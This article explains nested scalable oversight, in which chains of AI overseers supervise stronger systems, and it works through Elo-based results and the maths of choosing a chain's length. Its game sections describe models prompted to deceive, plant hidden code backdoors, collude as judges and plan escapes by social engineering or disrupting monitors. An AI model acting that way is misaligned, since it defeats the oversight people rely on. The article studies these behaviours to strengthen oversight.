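# Nested AI oversight: how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed, and how many steps it should have

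## What a nested oversight chain is

Nested oversight is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people responsible for them. A system that people already trust checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger system becomes trusted and checks a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the system that people wanted to supervise. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight, "scalable oversight" being the field's name for methods by which weaker supervisors oversee stronger systems. Each step in an oversight chain has one overseer and one overseen system.

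The problem behind the proposal is that judging work takes skill, just as doing it does. Developers steer their models largely by having people, or models that imitate people's grades, score the outputs, and then training the models to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This works as long as the grader can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which a single person can neither do nor take in enough of to grade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, gives the example of a person trying to rate a move by the Go program AlphaGo. It predicts that supervision will get harder as the gap in capability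 widens.

Grading errors in a predictable direction are worse than random ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the problem to a student being tested by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write what earns high marks, even while knowing the answers are flawed. Similarly, if a model understands its graders' mistakes, further training may only make it better at giving answers that look right.

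A simpler problem is the volume of AI output. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. They quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who sees no choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first copy wrote. This is AI overseeing AI, but it is not yet a chain, because the second copy is no weaker than the first and any reason to trust it would apply equally to the first.

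An overseer as strong as the system it oversees may be just as untrustworthy, while a weak overseer that people have vetted may miss things. The chain is meant to avoid both problems by keeping every overseer trusted and not much weaker than the system it oversees.

### A chain in three steps

Suppose developers have a model A, limited enough for people to vet directly. They can read its work, test it on problems with known answers and try to provoke it into misbehaving. They want to use D, a system far more capable than they are. They also have B and C, spaced at roughly even intervals of capability between A and D.

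In the first step, A oversees B. If B writes software, A might read every change B makes and flag anything that looks like a hidden flaw, and the developers would then correct or retrain B. Once they are satisfied, they promote B to overseer. In the second step, B oversees C in the same way, and in the third, C oversees D. People have vetted only A. Their confidence in D depends on the verdicts of A, B and C, and by the last step they could not have reached the verdict themselves.

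B must meet three conditions before the second step can begin. It must actually be trustworthy, which passing A's inspection doesn't guarantee, because B could have hidden something from A. It must also be good at inspecting. The developers have evidence that B writes honest code, but they now need it to recognise dishonest code by C, which is a different skill. Finally, B must continue to behave well in its new role. Shah and colleagues worry in particular about collusion, in which a misaligned judge (one whose aims differ from its developers') deliberately does not report the bad behaviour of the system it is judging.

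The next system also can't be too much more capable than its overseer. If training produced D directly after B, the chain would be missing C. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities do not make large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. This assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow in calendar time. If AI comes to do most AI research, training might still produce every system in the chain, but only weeks apart, and every inspection would have to keep up.

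An error at one step of a chain carries over to later steps. If B deceives A in the first step, an untrustworthy B then judges C in the second, and its approval is no evidence that C can be trusted, however careful the inspection looks. Engels and colleagues therefore count a chain as successful only if every step succeeds.

### Where the idea comes from

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (Christiano et al., 2018) proposes a training method called iterated amplification. It starts with a human expert and a model that answers questions at random. The expert breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes those to several copies of the model, and combines their answers. At first the copies are useless and the expert does all the work, but the model learns to imitate the answers that the whole team gives. Once it can handle simple questions, the team can handle slightly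 harder ones, and the model then learns those. The team is always a little more capable than the model alone, so the model can keep learning from it. The paper tests this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained directly on correct answers. The paper acknowledges that these tests leave open whether people can break up real problems in the same way.

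A month later, a group mostly at DeepMind published a similar scheme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). It builds on reward modelling, in which a user's feedback trains one model to predict what the user would approve of, and that model's scores then train an agent. In the recursive version, the user's feedback alone trains the first agent, and each agent then helps the user evaluate its successor. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helper might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the user need not read every draft in full. The scheme depends on the explicit assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. The group expected the user's share of the work to shrink as the sequence went on, with the user handing over details only after coming to trust the systems that would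 fill them in.

Leike and colleagues also raised the most important question for any chain, which is whether a small mistake by one agent leads to a larger one in its successor, or whether training could dampen mistakes along the way. They left this question open. But they wrote that if one could bound the accumulation of errors, one could argue by induction that the whole sequence is aligned, much as mathematicians prove a statement about all whole numbers by showing that it holds for the first and that each case guarantees the next.

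The most prominent presentation of the idea was OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023. The company planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and use it to help align much stronger systems. Shah and colleagues agree that alignment research should be automated where feasible, but they regard automation as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main goal.

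*Safety Cases* (2024), which covers ways of showing that a system is safe, makes a related argument. The increments there can be as simple as running a safe model twice as fast, then five times, and eventually a hundred times. If developers can argue at every stage that the model is not faking its good behaviour, they have more reason to trust the fastest version than if they had gone straight to it.

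Two laboratories restated the idea in 2025. In what Shah and colleagues call "bootstrapping", the previous generation, which has already been aligned, acts as the judge when a new system is being aligned. They say this suits a developer who is relying on the previous generation being well-intentioned, since such a judge should do its best, but does much less for one who wants protection in case the judge is misaligned too. Safeguards against a treacherous programmer do not carry over to a treacherous judge, so the judge needs its own tests, such as planted examples of bad behaviour that it should flag. A colluding judge does have to be consistent, because if it lets a bad action through only half the time, the other half is probably enough to expose the system it is protecting.

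Anthropic calls the idea "recursive oversight" and describes it in terms of the training signal. Developers start with an imperfect signal R, such as the approval of human graders. They train AI assistants on R, use them to help construct a better signal R′, and ideally repeat the process to get R″ and so on. This is a looser idea than the chain of A, B, C and D, because each round is meant to improve the grading, and there is no single point at which a system passes or fails.

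Engels and colleagues cite most of these proposals as forerunners, but they treat each step as a contest with a winner. The overseer, which they call the Guard, tries to catch or contain the overseen system, which they call Houdini. Each step therefore has a probability of success that can be used in calculations, unlike a training signal, which is only better or worse. This loses some realism, since a real inspection may succeed in part. Chains of this kind also remain largely a plan, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

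### Elo ratings

Engels and colleagues quantified each contest using the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for rating chess players. Each player has a single rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will beat the other, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change the predictions. The ratings are chosen so that their predictions match the actual wins and losses as closely as possible.

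If G is the overseer's rating and H is the overseen system's rating, the probability p that the overseer wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H - G)/400}}$$

The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions, chosen so that every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. With equal ratings, the exponent is zero, the denominator is 2, and the overseer wins 50% of the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time (odds of about 3.2 to 1 against), and one 400 points behind wins 9% of the time (10 to 1 against). The formula is symmetrical, so an overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time. The probability never reaches 0 or 1, however large the difference in rating.

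The ratings in the formula are game ratings, which measure skill at one particular oversight contest. Engels and colleagues measure general capability separately, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. These scores (general Elo) are also on an Elo scale. The distinction matters because catching a deception and carrying one out are different skills, so two equally capable models may be badly matched when one has to hide a flaw in a program and the other has to find it. The overseer's advantage at equal capability is the amount by which its game rating exceeds its opponent's when the two have the same general capability, and the results depend heavily on it.

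### Why the number of steps matters

Developers can choose how many steps to use to cover a fixed distance. More steps make the gap in each one smaller, which gives each overseer a better chance of succeeding, but each added step is also one more that can fail. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook section on the 2018 method, shows how small risks build up: if a model goes wrong 1% of the time, a process that needs ten of its decisions to be right fails 9.6% of the time.

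Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that a whole chain succeeds by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds. This assumes that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. They warn that in real oversight, dependencies between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

This invented example shows how the two effects oppose each other. The total gap in general capability is 400 points, and each point of general capability adds one point to the game rating in either role. The table compares an overseer that has a 400-point advantage at equal capability with one that has none.

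| Steps | Capability gap in each step | With a 400-point advantage: each step | With a 400-point advantage: whole chain | With no advantage: each step | With no advantage: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% | 43% | 0.1% |

With the advantage, going from one step to two raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%. Adding more steps lowers it, because even an overseer exactly as capable as its opponent wins only 91% of the time in this example. Each added step therefore has at least a 9% chance of failing, while the smaller capability gaps make the other steps only slightly safer.

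Without the advantage, splitting the distance never helps, because the overseer has to win every step and has at most a 50% chance of winning each one. A chain in this example is therefore worth building only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight when the two systems are equally capable. This has to be measured, and Engels and colleagues set out to measure whether overseeing is easier, and by how much, with four games between language models.

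## Experiments on a single step of oversight

Engels and colleagues ran their games with 14 language models, all from early 2025 or before. The weakest was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta with an Arena score of 1103, and the strongest was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a score of 1377. On the Elo scale, this 274-point gap means that people comparing the two models' answers would prefer GPT-4o's about 83% of the time. Each model oversaw all 14, including a copy of itself, so a full set of matches gave 196 win rates.

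The group then estimated two game ratings for each model from the win rates, one as overseer and one as overseen system. They repeated the estimation on 200 random resamplings of the data to see how much chance might have affected the ratings. Finally, they plotted the game ratings against Arena scores and fitted a separate curve for each role.

The slope of a curve is the game rating that models gain per point of Arena score. With a slope of 0.5, a model 100 Arena points ahead of another has a game rating 50 points higher. If the overseers' slope is steeper than the overseen systems' slope, the overseers' advantage at equal capability grows as both sides improve, so oversight gets easier. If it is shallower, that advantage shrinks and eventually reverses, so oversight gets harder.

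### The double ReLU curve

General capability doesn't always help in a game. A toddler who cannot make legal chess moves will lose every game, and a slightly cleverer toddler will too. At the other extreme, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and extra intelligence gains them nothing. Engels and colleagues therefore expected game ratings to stay flat up to some level of general capability $g_1$, rise until a second level $g_2$, and then stay flat again. They assumed that the rising part is a straight line:

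$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is general Elo, $E$ is game Elo, and $\alpha$ is the slope of the rising part. They call this curve a "double ReLU" because it has the shape of one ReLU subtracted from another. A ReLU is a function common in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

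A given set of models may not cover all three parts. If someone rated the chess skill of every student at MIT, for example, the results would probably include neither people who can't move the pieces nor perfect players. The group therefore fitted four versions of the curve to each set of ratings: a straight line (two parameters), a line with a flat part at the bottom or at the top (three parameters each), and the full curve (four). Extra parameters never make a fit worse, so picking the closest fit would always favour the full curve. The group instead used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity:

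$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the data under the best version of that fit. The fit with the lowest score is chosen. An extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it lowers the score overall only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. With about 14 points on each curve, one or two unusual models could change which fit is chosen.

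The group first tried the curve on Counting-to-21, a game that doesn't involve oversight. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and then making sure each pair of turns covers five numbers, which lands them on 6, 11, 16 and 21. If the opponent says three numbers, for instance, the first player says two. Each model wrote a short program to play the game, and the programs competed. A program that crashed or broke the rules lost.

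All three parts of the curve appeared. The weakest models all had low ratings because their programs often made illegal moves. Ratings then rose roughly in a straight line and levelled off once the programs had mastered the winning strategy, with first players rated above second players. This supports the shape of the curve, but ratings have to level off in a game with a simple perfect strategy. Nobody knows of a perfect strategy for deceiving an overseer or for catching a deceiver, so we can't tell from Counting-to-21 where the curves for oversight would level off, or whether they would.

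### Mafia

Engels and colleagues used a six-player version of the party game Mafia. Five villagers are the overseers, and one Mafia player is the overseen system. The villagers do not know who the Mafia player is. Each night, the Mafia player eliminates a villager. Each day, the survivors hold three rounds of discussion, speaking in random order, and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, who wins by surviving until only one villager is left.

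The models played with some subtlety. In one game between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a villager described how she would play as the Mafia and challenged another player to say what she would do differently. The other player, who was the Mafia, avoided the question by saying that a different answer might only make her look more suspicious.

Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with model capability. They rose faster for villagers, which suggests that detection improves faster than deception as models become more capable. The villagers' win rate ranged from roughly 20% to nearly 100%, depending on the pairing. The group does not report how many games each pairing played.

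Villagers have a large built-in advantage, however. Judging by the study's prompts, the game opens with a night, which leaves four villagers and the Mafia player on the first day. If everyone voted at random, the villagers would have a one-in-five chance of catching the Mafia player that day and, if they missed, a one-in-three chance the next day, for a 47% chance of winning overall. Villagers in Mafia therefore seem to be an exception to Engels and colleagues' statement that random players almost never win in games other than Debate. In the pairings where villagers won only 20% of the time, the discussion apparently left them worse off than voting at random.

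The villagers also know that one player is a deceiver, but a real overseer has to decide whether anything is wrong at all, and may read thousands of honest pieces of work for each dishonest one. The five villagers can also compare suspicions, whereas each step in a chain has one overseer. The group tested only this version of the game and notes that other versions could give different slopes. For example, a second Mafia player could collude with the first, or the villagers could be models of differing ability.

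In Mafia and the other games, models behave dishonestly because their prompts tell them to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to deceive, but could not train the many models whose developers keep them private. They acknowledge that prompting may understate what an adversarial model can do. Prompting could also bias the slopes. Developers train their models to be honest and harmless, so a model may deceive less well than it could when asked, but this training does not discourage it from catching a deceiver. If the more capable models have also had more of this training, the measured slope for deception is too shallow.

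Studies of similar games partly support the Mafia result. In one of them, Among Us, most players are crewmates who complete simple tasks around a map, while a minority of impostors try to eliminate them without getting caught (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of AI agents playing a 3D version of Among Us, describes two earlier findings. O'Gara found in 2023 that stronger models deceived better in a game called Hoodwinked, mainly by arguing more persuasively rather than by acting differently. This fits the rising slope for the Mafia role. Milkowski and Weninger found in 2026 that models playing Among Us equivocate much more than they lie outright. An overseer that looks for false statements would miss much of this equivocation.

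*Lies We Can See* reports that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) detected deception in a text version of Among Us from the models' internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it produces an answer. One of their tools was the linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in those numbers. Villagers in Mafia, by contrast, have only the other players' words and votes. Developers could give each overseer in a chain access to the activations of the system it oversees, so the slope for villagers may not apply to the best overseer they could build.

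### Debate

In Debate, two copies of the overseen model argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The overseer then reads the transcript and wins if it picks the correct answer. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four public datasets: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts; and PrOntoQA, which tests logical reasoning. Some of the questions depended on texts that the overseer could not see.

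More capable judges were right more often, but the capability of the debaters made little difference. The group's main results are for TruthfulQA, and the pattern was similar on the other datasets. With only 20 questions, a judge who is right 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% against a given opponent, if each pairing debated each question once. Combining the results from many opponents reduces this error, although they all debated the same 20 questions.

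The flat slope for debaters is good news for oversight, but the design of the game explains much of it. The same model argues both sides, so a more capable model makes a better case for both the truth and the falsehood, and these two improvements roughly cancel out. A system that reported to its overseer with nobody to contradict it might therefore become more dangerous as it improved.

They cancel out only if the debaters really oppose each other. Here the prompts ensured this, but two copies of a misaligned model could share an aim, and the one defending the truth could argue badly on purpose. Even sincere opponents are trying to win over the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental tension in debate, because what persuades a judge may not be true.

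The true slope for debaters may even be slightly negative, meaning that judges do better when the debaters are stronger. An earlier paper, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than previous research had suggested. Engels and colleagues treated any slightly negative slope in their games as noise and set it to zero for their later calculations. If they did this for Debate, they may have removed a small real effect in the overseer's favour.

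The judges' slope may also be misleading. A judge that already knows the answer to a TruthfulQA question can pick the right side without learning anything from the debate, and more capable models know more. A score based only on the final verdict therefore can't distinguish better judging from prior knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that researchers should record what judges believe before a debate, because judges may already know the answer and AI judges may have seen the question in training. In a chain, the overseer would often not know whether the claims it checks are true, so only better judging would help.

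### Backdoor Code

In Backdoor Code, the overseen model adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the overseer inspects the result. The overseen model succeeds only if the edited program still passes a set of tests that the model can't see, the program fails on one case that the model specifies, and the overseer doesn't notice the flaw.

Overseers had higher ratings than overseen systems across the range of models, and they won roughly 50% to 90% of the time, depending on the pairing. Engels and colleagues explain that writing a successful flaw is difficult because the hidden tests are thorough. However, as models became more capable, their ratings as overseers hardly changed, while their ratings as overseen systems rose steeply. If both trends continued, a future model would be better at planting flaws than at finding them.

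A further analysis by Engels and colleagues shows that the slope was steep because more capable models produced more edits that met the two technical conditions. Once an edit met those conditions, it was no more likely to get past the overseer if a more capable model had written it. The overseer in this comparison was always Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

The overseer wins whenever an attempt fails the tests, even if it would have missed the flaw. Suppose that each attempt that passes the tests has a 50% chance of getting past the overseer. A model whose attempts pass the tests 20% of the time will then win 10% of its games, and one whose attempts pass 80% of the time will win 40%. By the Elo formula, the second model's rating is about 310 points higher, although it is no better at hiding flaws.

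Gains of this kind are limited. If the model in this example improved until every attempt worked, it would win 50% of its games, which would add only about 70 more points. Any further increase would have to come from better concealment or worse inspection, so the steep slope may not continue far beyond the models that the group tested. The overseers' high ratings also partly reflect their opponents' programming failures, and the overseers will lose this advantage as models become better programmers.

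### Wargames

Engels and colleagues invented Wargames for the study. The simulation is set at OpenMind, a fictional company that is close to building artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person. The overseen model plays the company's AI and is told to gain trust and try to escape. The overseer plays a monitor that tries to stop it. Each turn represents a month, in which both players send five planned actions to a narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which combines the two plans into a single story and tells each player what it would have learned. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Only 13 models took part, because Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play.

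More capable models were clearly better monitors, but it is less clear whether they were better at playing the escaping AI. The group's paper describes the escaping AI's ratings as mostly constant, while their online summary says the ratings rose with general capability, though more slowly and less consistently than the monitors' ratings. The group tried to make capability matter more in the escaping role by limiting each player to five actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results hardly changed.

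One explanation is that planning an escape doesn't depend much on general capability, at least among these models. Another is that the narrator couldn't recognise a better plan. Nothing in Wargames actually happens, so an escape succeeds if the narrator writes that it does. The narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is weaker by Arena score than the GPT-4o model whose plans it had to judge, so it faced the same difficulty as any weak overseer. It was also one of the players, and may have been less likely to detect flaws in plans it would have made itself.

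The game produces varied behaviour. The group asked a later model, Gemini 2.5, to review 100 summaries of games, then sorted the AI's strategies into eight categories, including social engineering, acquiring resources and disrupting the monitor. But a language model's account of an escape comes at least partly from fiction. Engels and colleagues note that Anya Sharma, a security expert in the simulation, seems to be a character from a chatbot role-playing site.

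### The slopes compared

The table summarises the four games. The win rates are approximate and cover all pairings, from weak overseers facing strong opponents to strong overseers facing weak opponents. Engels and colleagues plot the slopes as lines and describe them in words.

| Game | Overseer's win rate | Overseer's slope | Overseen system's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 20–100% | Steep | Rising, but less steep |
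| Debate | 40–90% | Rising | About flat |
| Backdoor Code | 50–90% | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Wargames | 20–80% | Rising | Flat or slightly rising |

In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general capability than their opponents did. The group concludes that developers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater capability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

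However, the one unfavourable result may matter more than the three favourable ones, because developers cannot freely choose which tasks to oversee. The overseer of an AI that writes software has to check software, and Backdoor Code is closer to that work than a party game is. A system trying to evade oversight could also look for the task on which its overseer was weakest.

### Chatbot Arena scores as a measure of capability

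All of these slopes depend on Chatbot Arena scores, which record what people like. A model can score well because its answers are friendly, confident or neatly formatted. Engels and colleagues suspect that this happened in Counting-to-21, where some models played much worse than expected from their Arena scores. They consider the scores a reasonably reliable but imperfect measure of general intelligence, and cite criticism of the site by Singh and colleagues (2025).

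Random errors in the scores would make the fitted slopes too shallow for both roles. Some models would score too high by luck and others too low, which would spread the points horizontally on the graph and flatten the line fitted through them. The flat slopes in the study are therefore weaker evidence than the steep ones.

A bias towards persuasive answers might make Arena scores predict success better in some games than in others for reasons unrelated to general intelligence, because persuasiveness helps in a game of Mafia but probably not in inspecting code. This could explain part of the overseers' flat slope in Backdoor Code, but it can't explain the whole result, because the same scores predicted success in the other role quite well. Repeating the fits with another measure of capability, such as results on a range of exams, would show how much the slopes depend on using Arena scores.

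The narrow range of scores also limits the study. No overseer faced an opponent more than 274 points above it, so any prediction for a larger gap assumes that the lines continue.

### Evidence from newer models

Much of the later work on single steps of oversight has focused on debate, including a journal article by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Of these studies, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests the newest models, in debates about code, logic and mathematics. It compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Debate gave better results only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The successful pairings included Claude Opus 4.5 judging debates by Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash judging debates by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

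The double ReLU curve predicts a threshold like this, since its first part is flat. For an oversight chain, it would mean that the first overseer must reach a minimum capability before debate helps at all, however small the gap to the next system. However, the comparison with Engels and colleagues' results is loose. One reader objected that the method looked more like a grader with extra structure than a debate between adversaries. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team agreed that it was not adversarial and described it as closer to collaborative debate. Models that cooperate in finding the answer are easier to oversee than one that is trying to mislead.

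*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, found that debate helped human judges correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI judges, after taking prior beliefs into account. Human judges who began with less confidence benefited more. The result for AI judges may be compatible with what Elasky and colleagues found, if those judges were below the threshold. It is less encouraging for chains, because the overseers in a chain are weaker AI models, and the results for human judges would apply only to vetting the first overseer.

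These studies measure whether debate improves a judge's accuracy, so they do not provide new values for the two slopes. But they make the judges' rising slope in Debate harder to interpret, because some of it may come from judges that already knew the answers.

Newer models would probably make more difference in Backdoor Code than in the other games. The strongest model in the original study often failed to write a working flaw. Current models, which already write most of the new code at leading laboratories, would probably fail much less often. The outcome would then depend mostly on whether the overseer could find a working flaw, which the original study tested in only one comparison, with one fairly weak overseer.

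## The mathematics of the chain and its optimal number of steps

The four games give an overseer's chance of winning a single contest. To turn such chances into an estimate for a whole chain, Engels and colleagues assume that game Elo rises in a straight line with general Elo in both roles, and that the systems in the chain are evenly spaced in general Elo. The result then depends on five quantities:

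- $D$, the total gap in general Elo between the first overseer and the final system
- $d$, the game gap, which is the final system's game Elo minus the first overseer's
- $m_G$, the slope of the overseers' line
- $m_H$, the slope of the overseen systems' line
- $n$, the number of steps

$D$ is always positive, because otherwise developers would already have a trusted overseer at least as capable as the final system. $d$ can be negative, since a final system that is far more capable in general may still be worse at evading oversight than the first overseer is at catching it.

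### From two lines to one formula

Since only differences in Elo matter, the first overseer's game rating can be zero. Each promotion moves the overseer up by $D/n$ points of general Elo, which adds $m_G D/n$ points to its game rating. The overseer in step $j$ has had $j-1$ promotions, so its rating is

$$G_j = (j-1)\,\frac{m_G D}{n}$$

The overseen systems' line has to pass through the final system, whose game rating is $d$. Following the line back down to the first overseer's level of capability gives $d - m_H D$. The system in step $j$ is $j$ intervals above that level, so its rating is

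$$H_j = d - m_H D + j\,\frac{m_H D}{n}$$

The overseer's chance in each step depends on the difference between these ratings:

$$H_j - G_j = d - m_H D + \frac{m_H D}{n} + (j-1)\,\frac{(m_H - m_G)D}{n}$$

The last term is the only one that changes from step to step, and it vanishes when the slopes are equal. If both slopes are 1, the difference is $d - D + D/n$ in every step. Putting this into the Elo formula and multiplying the $n$ identical probabilities, as if the steps were independent, gives the chain success probability:

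$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(d - D + D/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

With slopes of 1, the overseer's advantage at equal capability is $D - d$. The exponent reflects the overseen system's lead in each step, which is the size of the step minus that advantage. With an advantage of 200 points, an overseer has better than even odds against any system less than 200 points above it.

### Two worked cases

Engels and colleagues use the first case in this table, with $D = 500$ and $d = 300$, as an illustration. The overseer's advantage is 200 points. In the second case, $D = 800$ and $d = -200$, so the advantage is 1,000 points. A negative lead means the overseer has the higher game rating.

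| Steps | First case: overseen system's lead | Each step | Whole chain | Second case: overseen system's lead | Each step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% | −200 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | **18.4%** | −600 | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% | −733 | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% | −800 | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% | −840 | 99.2% | **96.1%** |
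| 6 | −117 | 66.2% | 8.4% | −867 | 99.3% | 96.0% |

In the first case, adding a second step cuts the overseen system's lead in each step from 300 points to 50. This nearly triples the overseer's chance of winning each step, which is just enough to make up for having to win twice. A third step raises that chance from 43% to 55%, which is too little to make up for having to win three times. Two steps are therefore best, but the chain still fails more than 80% of the time.

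In the second case, most of the benefit comes from the second step. Using five steps instead of four raises the success rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Any number from three to ten gives a success rate between 95% and 96.1%, so a developer who guessed the optimum wrongly would lose little. In the first case, using five steps instead of two would nearly halve the chance of success.

To find the optimum for a given $D$ and $d$, Engels and colleagues tried one step, then two, and so on until the chance of success started to fall. They repeated this for a wide range of values with slopes of 1. In some regions, using the best number of steps instead of one raised the natural logarithm of the odds of success from −3 to 3, which raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

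### Why the overseer needs an advantage

In the invented example of a 400-point gap, splitting the gap into steps never helped an overseer with no advantage, because even a tiny step had at most a 50% chance of success. The same holds whenever $d \geq D$. If both are 500, a single step succeeds 5.3% of the time and a chain of ten succeeds 0.02% of the time.

A short argument shows that one step is always best in such games. Let $Q$ be the odds against the overseer in a single step across the whole gap, so that $Q = 10^{d/400}$, and let $q$ be the odds against it in each of $n$ smaller steps. The single step succeeds with probability $1/(1+Q)$ and the chain with probability $1/(1+q)^n$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

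$$(1+q)^n = 1 + nq + \dots + q^n > 1 + q^n$$

From the formula for the exponent,

$$q^n = 10^{\,[d + (n-1)(d-D)]/400}$$

If $d$ equals $D$, the second part of this exponent is zero and $q^n$ equals $Q$. If $d$ is larger than $D$, $q^n$ is larger than $Q$. In both cases $(1+q)^n$ exceeds $1 + Q$, so the chain is less likely to succeed than the single step.

Engels and colleagues use calculus to prove that $n^* = 1$ when $d = D$ and that $n^*$ tends to 1 as $d$ grows without limit. For the games in between, they report that one step "appears" best in their numerical results. The argument above covers all these cases.

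An advantage is necessary for a chain to help, but it is not sufficient. Comparing $(1+q)^2$ with $1+Q$ shows that two steps beat one only when

$$10^{D/800}\left(1 - 10^{-(D-d)/400}\right) > 2$$

The bracket is always less than 1, so $10^{D/800}$ must be greater than 2, which means $D$ must be more than 241 points. With slopes of 1, splitting a smaller gap never helps, however large the overseer's advantage. For comparison, the models in the four games spanned 274 points.

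The advantage needed for a second step to help shrinks as the gap grows, from 112 points when $D = 500$ to 21 points when $D = 1{,}000$. But with an advantage of 21 points and a gap of 1,000, the overseer succeeds only about 0.4% of the time with either one step or two. A chain can therefore improve on a single step and still be very likely to fail.

### The best size for a step

To locate the optimum in games that favour the overseer, Engels and colleagues treat $n$ as if it could be a fraction and differentiate. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of the success probability, $-n\ln(1+q)$, which peaks at the same place. Its rate of change is

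$$\frac{q}{1+q}\cdot\frac{D\ln 10}{400\,n} \;-\; \ln(1+q)$$

The first term is the gain from making every step smaller, and the second is the loss from adding one more step. The optimal $n$ is where the two balance. No formula gives its exact value, because $q$ depends on $n$, but the answer becomes simple when the game is very easy for the overseer.

As $d$ tends to minus infinity, $q$ tends to zero. For very small $q$, both $q/(1+q)$ and $\ln(1+q)$ are almost equal to $q$, which then cancels from the two terms. What remains is

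$$n^* \to \frac{D \ln 10}{400} \approx \frac{D}{174}$$

The ideal step in an easy game is thus about 174 points. For $D = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 8.63 steps and the numerical search gives nine. For $D = 800$, the formula gives 4.6 steps, close to the five in the second worked case.

The number 174 comes from the units of the Elo scale. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, first writes the rating formula with base $e$ (about 2.718), then changes the base to 10 for convenience. With base $e$, a one-unit lead multiplies the odds by $e$. The same lead is $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 points, on the chess scale.

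This unit is the best step size because, when failures are rare, a chain's chance of failing is roughly the number of steps times the chance of failing at each one. Halving the step size from two units to one doubles the number of steps but divides the risk in each by 2.7, so the chain's total risk falls. Halving it again, to half a unit, doubles the number of steps but divides the risk in each by only 1.6, so the total risk rises.

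Steps should never be much smaller than 174 points, even in harder games. Since $\ln(1+q)$ is always greater than $q/(1+q)$, adding a step lowers the chain's chance of success whenever the existing steps are 174 points or less. Rounding to a whole number of steps can make them slightly smaller than that, as in the second worked case, where five steps of 160 points are best.

Harder games call for larger steps. If each step covers $s$ points and the overseer's advantage is $a$, the logarithm of the chain's success probability is

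$$-\frac{D}{s}\,\ln\!\left(1 + 10^{(s-a)/400}\right)$$

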